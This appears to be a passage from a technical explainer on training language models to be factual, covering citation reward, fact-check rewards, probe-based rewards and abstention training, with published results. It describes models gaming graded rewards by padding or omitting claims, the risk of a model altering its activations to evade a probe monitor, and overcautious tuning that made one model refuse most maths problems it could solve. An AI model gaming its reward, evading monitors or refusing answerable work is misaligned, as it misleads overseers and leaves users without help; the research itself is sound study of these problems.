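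### Citations that do not explain the answer

A model may recall an answer from its training and then attach a passage that happens to agree, so that the citation supports the answer without having influenced it. Researchers call this post-rationalisation. GopherCite's format allowed it, because the model wrote its claim before it chose a quotation. The source pages were in the model's context while it wrote, but Menick and colleagues did nothing to ensure that it used them.

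If a reader only wants to know whether a claim is true, a passage found after the model wrote its answer may be as useful as one the model actually used, provided that the search was fair. The difference matters more to a doctor who needs to know whether a diagnosis came from the patient's scan or from what is common among similar patients. The doctor can't tell by comparing the diagnosis with the scan, since the two would match either way.

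*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) measures how much search results influence an agent's next step. After each search, it computes the probability of that step with the results visible and again with them masked. The agent earns extra reward for steps that the results made more likely. The reward applies to the steps of a search rather than to the citations in the final answer, and an agent can be influenced by a page it has misread, so someone still has to check whether the source supports the claim.

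## Using automated fact-checking as the reward

Citations make an answer easier to check, but someone still has to check it. Developers can build that step into training by having a program compare each answer's claims with evidence. Training then uses the resulting score, called a fact-check reward, to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Confident wording alone does not raise the reward, and any error the program detects lowers it.

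### What changes from RLHF

The language model still writes several answers to each prompt, and training still makes the better ones more likely, using either DPO on preference pairs or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Automated fact-checking replaces human comparisons, and the reward model trained on them, at least for judging facts. Strictly speaking, this is no longer RLHF, because the feedback on facts doesn't come from people.

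Many developers score quality separately, since a fact-check doesn't measure whether an answer is clear, useful or on topic. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, combines a checklist of facts with a score from an ordinary preference reward model and a penalty for long answers.

### Preference pairs from a fact-checker

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, set the pattern that FLAME and others followed. They wanted to avoid human checking, which took professionals about nine minutes per biography and had cost another team about $2,000 for 505 biographies. Their method has five steps:

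1. The model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each one into atomic claims.
3. A program scores every claim, and the biography's score is the average.
4. Every two biographies with different scores form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the better answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320.
5. The model goes through instruction tuning on the sampled biographies, then DPO on the pairs.

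They tried two ways of scoring a claim. One follows FActScore, in which a small model judges whether Wikipedia supports the claim. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. The score is the most common answer's share of the 20, so 16 answers of "cello" give 0.8.

This second score measures how consistently the model answers a question, whether or not the biography gave the same answer. If the biography had called Yo-Yo Ma a flautist, the claim would still have scored 0.8. A misconception the model repeats consistently would also score well.

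The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training set. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own RLHF version of the model.

| | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct, biographies | Share correct, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
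| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| DPO, self-consistency score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

Compared with instruction tuning alone, training on the Wikipedia score removed more than half of the wrong facts and added correct ones, so the model had not simply learned to write less. Training on self-consistency removed about as many errors from the biographies but lost a few correct facts. It is still attractive for subjects without a good reference work.

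Tian and colleagues also paid people to check a sample of answers from Llama 1, which guards against a model that has only learned to score well on FActScore. For biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. For medical answers, the share rose by 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore, so the human check did not confirm about a third of the gain FActScore measured.

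The method also works on top of RLHF. Applied to Llama 2 Chat, it raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 74.8% to 83.1% without reducing the number of correct facts. However, the tuned models wrote plainer, less conversational sentences, and some biographies gave events out of order.

### Correcting pairs that people got wrong

A developer who already has human preference pairs can repair them instead of building new ones. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) call their version of this F-DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They give the example of a rater who prefers a fluent answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the one-word answer "Canberra".

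F-DPO starts by labelling every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. If both have the same label, the original preference stands. The method then changes the DPO loss for pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual:

m = log(π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))

loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ))

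Ordinary DPO sets λ to 0, and its training pushes less on a pair as m grows. With β at 0.1, the push falls to 12% of its maximum when m reaches 20. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, which keeps the push above 99.9% at the same point. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between true and false answers long after ordinary DPO would have shifted mostly to other pairs.

The training set had 45,000 pairs from a public preference collection, some with synthetic errors. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

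| Model and test | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, held-out prompts | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, held-out prompts | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, held-out prompts | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models tested less factual on the held-out prompts, which fits the evidence that preference data favours confident errors. F-DPO improved six of the seven. Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from the margin, which alone brought the rate down to 15.0%, compared with 28.0% for swapping alone.

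The fall from 42.4% to 8.4% is probably the most favorable measure of F-DPO, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general prompts, Qwen3-8B made more errors after F-DPO than before, although its error rate was very low to begin with.

The judge also scored factuality rather loosely. In one example, it gave 1 out of 10 to a response that agreed to write instructions for breaking an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the request was illegal, and 9 to a refusal. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide stronger evidence because they have fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on them rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

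### How models game a graded score

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers for the checker to score, so it has many more chances to learn to exploit gaps in the scoring.

Precision, the share of claims that are true, is the obvious reward. A model can raise it by leaving out useful facts or adding filler. For example, a model might write ten claims about a minor painter. It is sure of six, which are all true, and less sure of the other four, three of which are true. Cutting those four would raise precision from 90% to 100%, but it would remove three true claims along with the false one. Keeping all ten and adding ten safe, true remarks about painting in general would raise precision to 95%.

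| Reward | Full biography | Safe claims only | Full biography plus padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false claims | 9 and 1 | 6 and 0 | 19 and 1 |
| Precision | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| True ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Same, plus 0.1 × ln(1 + true claims) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| True ÷ (all claims + 1), plus 0.1 if a judge likes the answer | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

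When the reward is plain precision, the model scores highest by cutting claims. Any claim less likely to be true than the answer's current average lowers the expected score, even one that is 75% likely to be right. Adding a bonus for detail still doesn't put the full biography first, because padding earns the bonus more easily. In the fifth row, the full biography ranks first because it is the only answer a judge prefers to a reference answer.

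Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta ran into both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before giving a long answer. In the instruction-tuning stage, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and used the most precise one as the demonstration. The resulting model was more precise but stated about 25% fewer correct facts. In an early reinforcement learning experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and then gave a long list of correct facts about it.

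Their eventual reward has three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

A fast version of VeriScore counts the claims in an answer (T) and how many of them web search results support (F). An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, which played no part in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

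| Reward parts | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
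| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The run with precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate, so a developer who tracked only precision would have picked the run whose answers the judge preferred least often. The precision-only run made fewer claims, about 40 per answer instead of 46, but more of them were supported. The "+ 1" in the formula may have kept its answers detailed, because it slightly rewards stating more true claims. One true claim scores 0.5, and ten score 0.91.

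The paper's main results, a 23.1-point rise in precision and 23% more supported claims, come from the run with λ set to 0, which switches off the detail term, the third part of the reward. That term is better understood as a setting for developers who want longer answers and will accept more errors. DPO with the same starting data reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

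### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, dropped the grading. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved evidence, and 0 if it finds any. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. It works as follows:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 selects prompts that call for facts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. A Google search based on the recorded answer then finds up to ten web pages for each prompt. Prompts with fewer than three pages drop out.
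2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the passages and the whole answer at once, and gives the 0 or 1.
5. GRPO compares each score with the average for the eight answers. If three pass, the average is 0.375, so training raises the probability of those three and lowers that of the other five. A KL penalty limits the total change.

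According to the ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate by 39.3% on long answers and 54.4% on short ones. The table gives figures from the 2025 version, which agree to within rounding. The first two columns show the share of unsupported claims, and the next two show the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt allowed "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

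| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA (short facts) | GPQA (graduate science) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
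| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on scores from a general quality judge made long answers less factual. Errors had little effect on those scores. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the mistake in one sample answer, the answer's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Binary RAR cut the biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model cut was wrong. This result is much better than the painter example suggests. Most of Qwen3-8B's original claims were wrong, but the model could evidently distinguish the weak ones from the rest.

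The gain on short questions came from declining to answer. The trained model said "I don't know" to 55.2% of PopQA questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. The tradeoff was worse on GPQA, with about 22 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones per 100. When the model was told to give its best guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA), so it had not lost knowledge.

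The models mostly kept their other skills, as measured by ten tests of chat, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The largest fall for Qwen3-8B was two points, on a test of following precise instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B did about as well. Its hallucination rate on long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and its average skill score fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, then reported results on the same tests, so the scores may be a little better than they would be on new ones.

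### Why it is harder to game, and why the model keeps talking

Under a graded score, a model can raise the score of a biography that has one wrong date by adding ten true remarks about painting. The all-or-nothing score removes this incentive to pad, because a biography with an error gets 0 and one without errors gets 1, with or without the extra remarks.

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). All answers that pass have r = 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same amount. If the starting model was three times as likely to write one error-free answer as another, the ideal policy is too. It therefore keeps the starting model's preference for clear and relevant answers among those that pass. The 2026 version proves a result of this kind. A graded reward doesn't preserve these ratios, because it gives error-free answers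 different scores based on features such as the number of claims.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards that shared some features with theirs. One gave 1 if more than half of the claims had support. Another was the share of claims that no passage contradicted. A third had the same checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. Answer quality on AlpacaEval fell with all three, because the models found a style that the checker scored highly or shifted towards true but less relevant statements. Using only the 0-or-1 score or only the whole-answer check is not enough.

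These results don't show that Binary RAR beats every graded reward, because the VeriScore baseline appears to have lacked a relevance judge. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments, the relevance judge kept the win rate above 50%.

A model can still earn a high reward by saying less. The checker's instructions state that omitting information is not an error, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every prompt would get full marks. The KL penalty discourages this. The starting model almost never answers a request for a recipe with "I don't know", so a model trained to do so would incur a large penalty, while an ordinary correct recipe earns the same reward from the checker with almost no penalty.

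When the model lacks a fact, the same formula favors abstention. Suppose the starting model answers a birthday question with "I don't know" 2% of the time and otherwise picks a date at random, so it gives the right date about 0.27% of the time. Only those two replies pass the check, so the ideal policy says "I don't know" 88% of the time. The model can learn correct dates only for people in the training prompts, but its tendency to say "I don't know" carries over to new people.

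Training still pushes the model towards shorter answers. If the starting model is equally likely to write 5 claims or 20, and each claim is 95% likely to be right, the short answer is free of errors 77% of the time and the long one 36%. The ideal policy then writes the short answer about two-thirds of the time. In one set of runs with β at 0.001, the shift was much larger, and the policy produced brief, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 stopped this. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 without this problem, so developers can't copy the setting from one model to another and have to track the number of correct claims during training.

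The all-or-nothing score also gives GRPO no training signal when all eight answers to a prompt fail, because every score then equals the average. If an answer has a 5% chance of being free of errors, this happens for two prompts in three. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem with short questions, where models learned little from rewards for correct facts if nearly every sampled answer was wrong. Graded scores largely avoid this problem. Very hard prompts, or prompts that call for very long answers, may therefore need a graded score or a better starting model.

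### Reading the reward from inside the model

Searching the web and running a large checker for every answer is slow. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to use the language model itself to judge whether its claims are true. Their method, RLFR, uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it processes text. A probe can sometimes detect that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it as fact.

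The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, label claims in answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B, then used the labels to train four probes. One finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the estimate is high, the model gets a chance to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and the reward is their score multiplied by a judge's ratings for legibility and relevance.

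The published result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only a small part of it belongs to the trained model.

| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors by itself | 10% |
| Seeing its own corrections makes it more careful in the rest of the answer | 35% |
| The corrections and retractions fix individual errors | 13% |

The trained model achieves the 10% without the probes. It does not do so by making fewer claims, since the number per answer stayed at about 63. The full figure also requires the probes to choose among 32 attempts at each correction. Even then, the system caught only 56% of hallucinations and dealt properly with 58% of those.

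Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing the rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. *Features as Rewards*, a summary on Goodfire's website, puts the cost of training at about $2,500, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Either figure implies a very large saving, though the saving doesn't account for the cost of the Gemini labels needed to train the probes.

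If the reward comes from a detector that reads the model's activations, the model might learn to change those activations and go on making the same errors. The detector would then no longer catch them. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on a model trained to satisfy human evaluators, which shows how badly a probe can do on a model that training has changed.

Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, so the policy could influence the reward only by changing what it wrote. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the policy's activations as on the copy's, which suggests that the policy had not learned to hide anything. The two probes that find hallucinations were not used in the reward, so they also remain usable as monitors.

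The frozen copy doesn't rule out ordinary reward hacking, since the policy could still find wordings that the probes wrongly score as good corrections. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation might change the result. Probes may also miss errors that web search could catch, because a false date that the model has firmly learned may produce much the same activations as a true one.

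### Rewarding the reasoning steps

A model that reasons before it answers can reach a correct answer through invented facts, and rewarding only the answer reinforces those inventions too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the share of reasoning sentences that the evidence supports to the reward for a correct answer. Tamo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in a grounding reward for hospital records and legal texts. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into atomic claims and checks them against a knowledge base. Its reward is the share of supported claims, from 0 to 1, plus 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer, and plus or minus 1 for format. On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, but refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7% and the share of right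 answers stayed at about 1.7%. The point for refusing could explain the whole change, so it is unclear how much checking the reasoning added.

### Where the checker runs out

A fact-check reward trains the model to match the checker's evidence, including any mistakes in it. If the checker relies on a gallery's web page that wrongly gives a painter's birthday as 2 October, a model that correctly writes 12 October loses reward and may learn the error.

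There are two ways to score a claim when evidence is missing, and both are imperfect. VeriScore counts a claim as wrong if the search results don't support it, which penalizes true statements about obscure subjects. Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so an invented prize passes if none of the saved pages mentions the painter's prizes. Even with this looser rule, unsupported claims fell sharply when Chen, Asai and colleagues tested long answers by the stricter standard of support. But their training prompts all came with at least three relevant pages, and the rule would be much weaker on subjects that the web barely covers.

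Checkers also make mistakes, and with an all-or-nothing reward, one false alarm fails the whole answer. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of true claims, an entirely true answer passes 90% of the time with 5 claims but 67% of the time with 20, which further encourages the model to write less. With a graded score, the same false alarms would lower both answers' scores by about 2% on average.

Errors that follow a pattern are more serious, because the policy can learn the pattern. An independent test, ideally with human checkers, would reveal whether it has, but few projects have run one on their trained models. Tian and colleagues ran one and found that part of the medical gain disappeared. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues relied on automatic judges and cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human checking. They used different models for training and evaluation, which helps, although two language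 models can make the same mistakes. Prasad and colleagues used the same Gemini set-up to label the training data and measure the results, and audited some of the labels by hand.

Speed determines which of these rewards are practical for a developer. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but their checker needed 32 high-end Nvidia H100 chips, on top of the 40 used for training and generating answers. Binary RAR ran its checker on eight of these chips. It processed answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward because it checks each answer in one pass, without splitting it into claims.

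No fact-checker can settle claims about historical causes or medical treatments that experts still dispute, or about the result of a future election. VeriScore leaves out claims that evidence can't settle, and Binary RAR accepts them unless a retrieved page contradicts them, so under either reward a model can avoid risk by replacing checkable facts with opinions and predictions. Chaduvula and colleagues' labelling instructions instead count anything vague or unverifiable as a hallucination, which would also penalise an honest account of a real dispute. Where sources conflict, the reward will tend to favour whichever view the retrieved pages repeat most, so a developer who wants the model to describe the disagreement has to write that into a rubric or demonstrations.

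## Training models to say when they do not know

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with their all-or-nothing fact-check reward, and it learned to answer "I don't know" to more than half of a set of short questions because the checker counts an abstention as free of errors. Developers can also teach abstention directly, through demonstrations or a reward with a separate value for abstaining. Either way, it is hard to get the model to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest.

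### Demonstrations built from the model's own mistakes

"I don't know" is a good demonstration only for a model that doesn't know the answer, so developers have to test the model before they write any. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers every question in the training set once.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one.
3. The program builds a demonstration from the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. It ends with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't.
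4. The model goes through ordinary instruction tuning on these demonstrations.

When the model is in use, the software adds the follow-up question after each answer and combines the probability of "sure" with that of the answer to get a confidence score.

R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in the demonstration even if the model got it wrong, so it still trains the model to state facts it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues later found that such training can make a model less accurate. A variant avoids this problem by replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

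Zhang, Diao and colleagues used average precision to measure whether models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A score of 100% means that every right answer ranked above every wrong one. On MMLU subjects that were absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4% with R-Tuning and 67.4% with ordinary instruction tuning. But on unseen subjects in another test, ParaRel, the smaller LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6%) than with ordinary instruction tuning (78.1%).

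A second version sorts the questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and a program computes the entropy of the answers:

u = −Σ f × ln f

Here f is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a five–five split gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This version generally scored higher than the first, although it marks a misconception as certain if the model repeats it ten times.

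*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to concentrate on unfamiliar questions. The model learns to respond to them as the demonstrations for such questions do, whether with a confident answer or with "I don't know".

Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 3 in 2024. Llama 3 generated questions about passages from its pretraining text, answered each question several times and judged its answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it generated a refusal, which Meta added to the training data.

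The number of attempts per question affects which questions count as unknown. With one attempt, a question that the model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being labeled "unsure". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of R-Tuning with 256 attempts per question, and used "I don't know" as the answer only if all 256 were wrong. This avoids labeling partly known facts as unknown, but it can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picks birthdays evenly at random would guess a person's birthday at least once in 256 attempts about half the time.

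### How refusals spread to questions the model can answer

Instruction tuning on demonstrations that answer "I don't know" raises the probability of that answer for every similar question. Suppose 40% of the birthday questions in a training set have that answer. A model that could tell which birthdays it knows would learn to decline only the others. Without that ability, it would minimize its training loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 40% for every birthday, including those it knows. Real models can partly tell what they know, so they fall between these two cases.

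The labels also go out of date, because they describe what the model knew before tuning, and tuning changes both its knowledge and its ability to retrieve it.

Wei, Yang and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested their tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before R-Tuning on factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 83.0% right and declined 0.7%. Afterward, it declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right.

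The refusals weren't the only cause. Instruction tuning on the same factual questions without any refusals cut GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%, probably because the short answers trained the model not to write out its working. At that accuracy, it is reasonable for the model to decline most mathematics problems. But the original model could solve five out of six of them, so users would get refusals where they used to get correct answers.

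### When guessing pays

John Schulman suggested using demonstrations to teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. What the model learns from reinforcement learning then depends on how the reward scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

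p − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The table shows the average score for answering at three penalties.

| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive tuning largely because tests score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". They prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and developers who choose between models by test score will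 choose the one that guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviews ten popular tests. Nine of them mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, a correct answer gains one and "I don't know" scores zero. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3. Several school examinations have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

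Kalai and colleagues want these instructions in the main tests that developers compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Researchers had built separate hallucination tests for years, but a model that does well on one of those still loses points on the main tests.

### Is a stated penalty enough?

Any particular penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that it is a reason to state the penalty. In the earlier example of two models taking a 100-question test, model A, which guesses at nearly everything, wins if errors aren't penalized, and the more cautious model B wins if each error loses a point. Whoever sets an unstated penalty therefore decides which model wins. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best at every setting by changing how often it answers. An evaluator can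 check for this by raising the stated penalty and seeing whether the model answers fewer questions and a larger share of its answers are correct.

The three grades are also crude, since they don't reflect how serious an error is and none fits an answer that omits a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that three grades are still better than two.

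A more serious objection is that tests are only one source of the incentive to guess. Reward models trained on human preferences also penalise hedging, so developers could fix every test and still train their models to guess. Users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so the model has to infer one, and training experiments suggest that it may not do so by itself.

### Rewarding correctness alone

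Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else (the k = 0 case). In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested how this affects refusals. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn competition problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. In every prompt, they told the model being tested to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

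One problem, about a row of consecutive numbers with one erased, was altered to leave out where the row starts. A model trained only on correctness assumed the row had 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with some unanswerable problems identified both the start and length of the row as unknown and declined to answer.

All four models that Song and colleagues tested refused less often after training that rewarded only correctness. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those.

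| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained on correctness alone | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused, altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct, GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Correct, 2023 American Mathematics Competitions | 57% | 50% |

The rise on factual questions is striking because the training contained only mathematics. However, those questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no known answer. Recognising that nobody can answer a question is a different skill from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge, which is what the question about Kalai's birthday requires. A model that refused every question would also score 100% on the first three rows, so those rows need a companion test of factual questions that the model can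 answer.

Faulty labels may explain part of the lost accuracy. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed, and some of those problems may still have had an answer. When a problem labeled unanswerable has an answer, training penalizes a correct solution and rewards a refusal. The right proportion of unanswerable problems also varies. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems when 10% of the training mix was unanswerable, but refused about 90% of them when the share was 30%. Raising the share to 50% cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on solvable problems from about 36% to 25%.

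### TruthRL

TruthRL trains a model to abstain without anyone deciding in advance which questions it should decline. Its reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer (k = 1), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so whether training encourages abstention depends on the model's other attempts. If the model gives two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the average reward is −0.25, so an abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With four right answers, two abstentions and two wrong ones, the average is +0.25 and an abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages abstention exactly when the model's wrong answers to a question outnumber its right ones. The average comes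 from the current model's answers, so it doesn't go out of date as R-Tuning's labels do.

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with search results. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents, and compared TruthRL with seven alternatives:

- the original model with a prompt;
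- instruction tuning on the correct answers;
- instruction tuning on the model's own reasoning, choosing attempts that ended in the right answer, or in "I don't know" for questions it never got right;
- R-Tuning;
- RLHF;
- reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), an earlier method for teaching models to refuse unknown questions;
- TruthRL's own set-up with a two-value reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

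The table shows Llama's results, with the share of abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

| Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG with documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | Four tests from memory: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Tuning on own reasoning | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
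| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| Two-value reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward, so they give the cleanest comparison. The two-value reward produced the most right answers and eliminated abstention, as the threshold formula predicts. When the models answered from memory, TruthRL gave 42.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the two-value reward, and 5.7 fewer right ones. Roughly one in eight of its abstentions therefore replaced a right answer, which is a net benefit if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good.

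When answering from memory, R-Tuning abstained about as often as TruthRL, but it gave 11 fewer right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It had not learned which questions to decline. On GSM8K, which is very different from the training questions, TruthRL declined only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model. The results on CRAG were similar with each of three language models as the judge.

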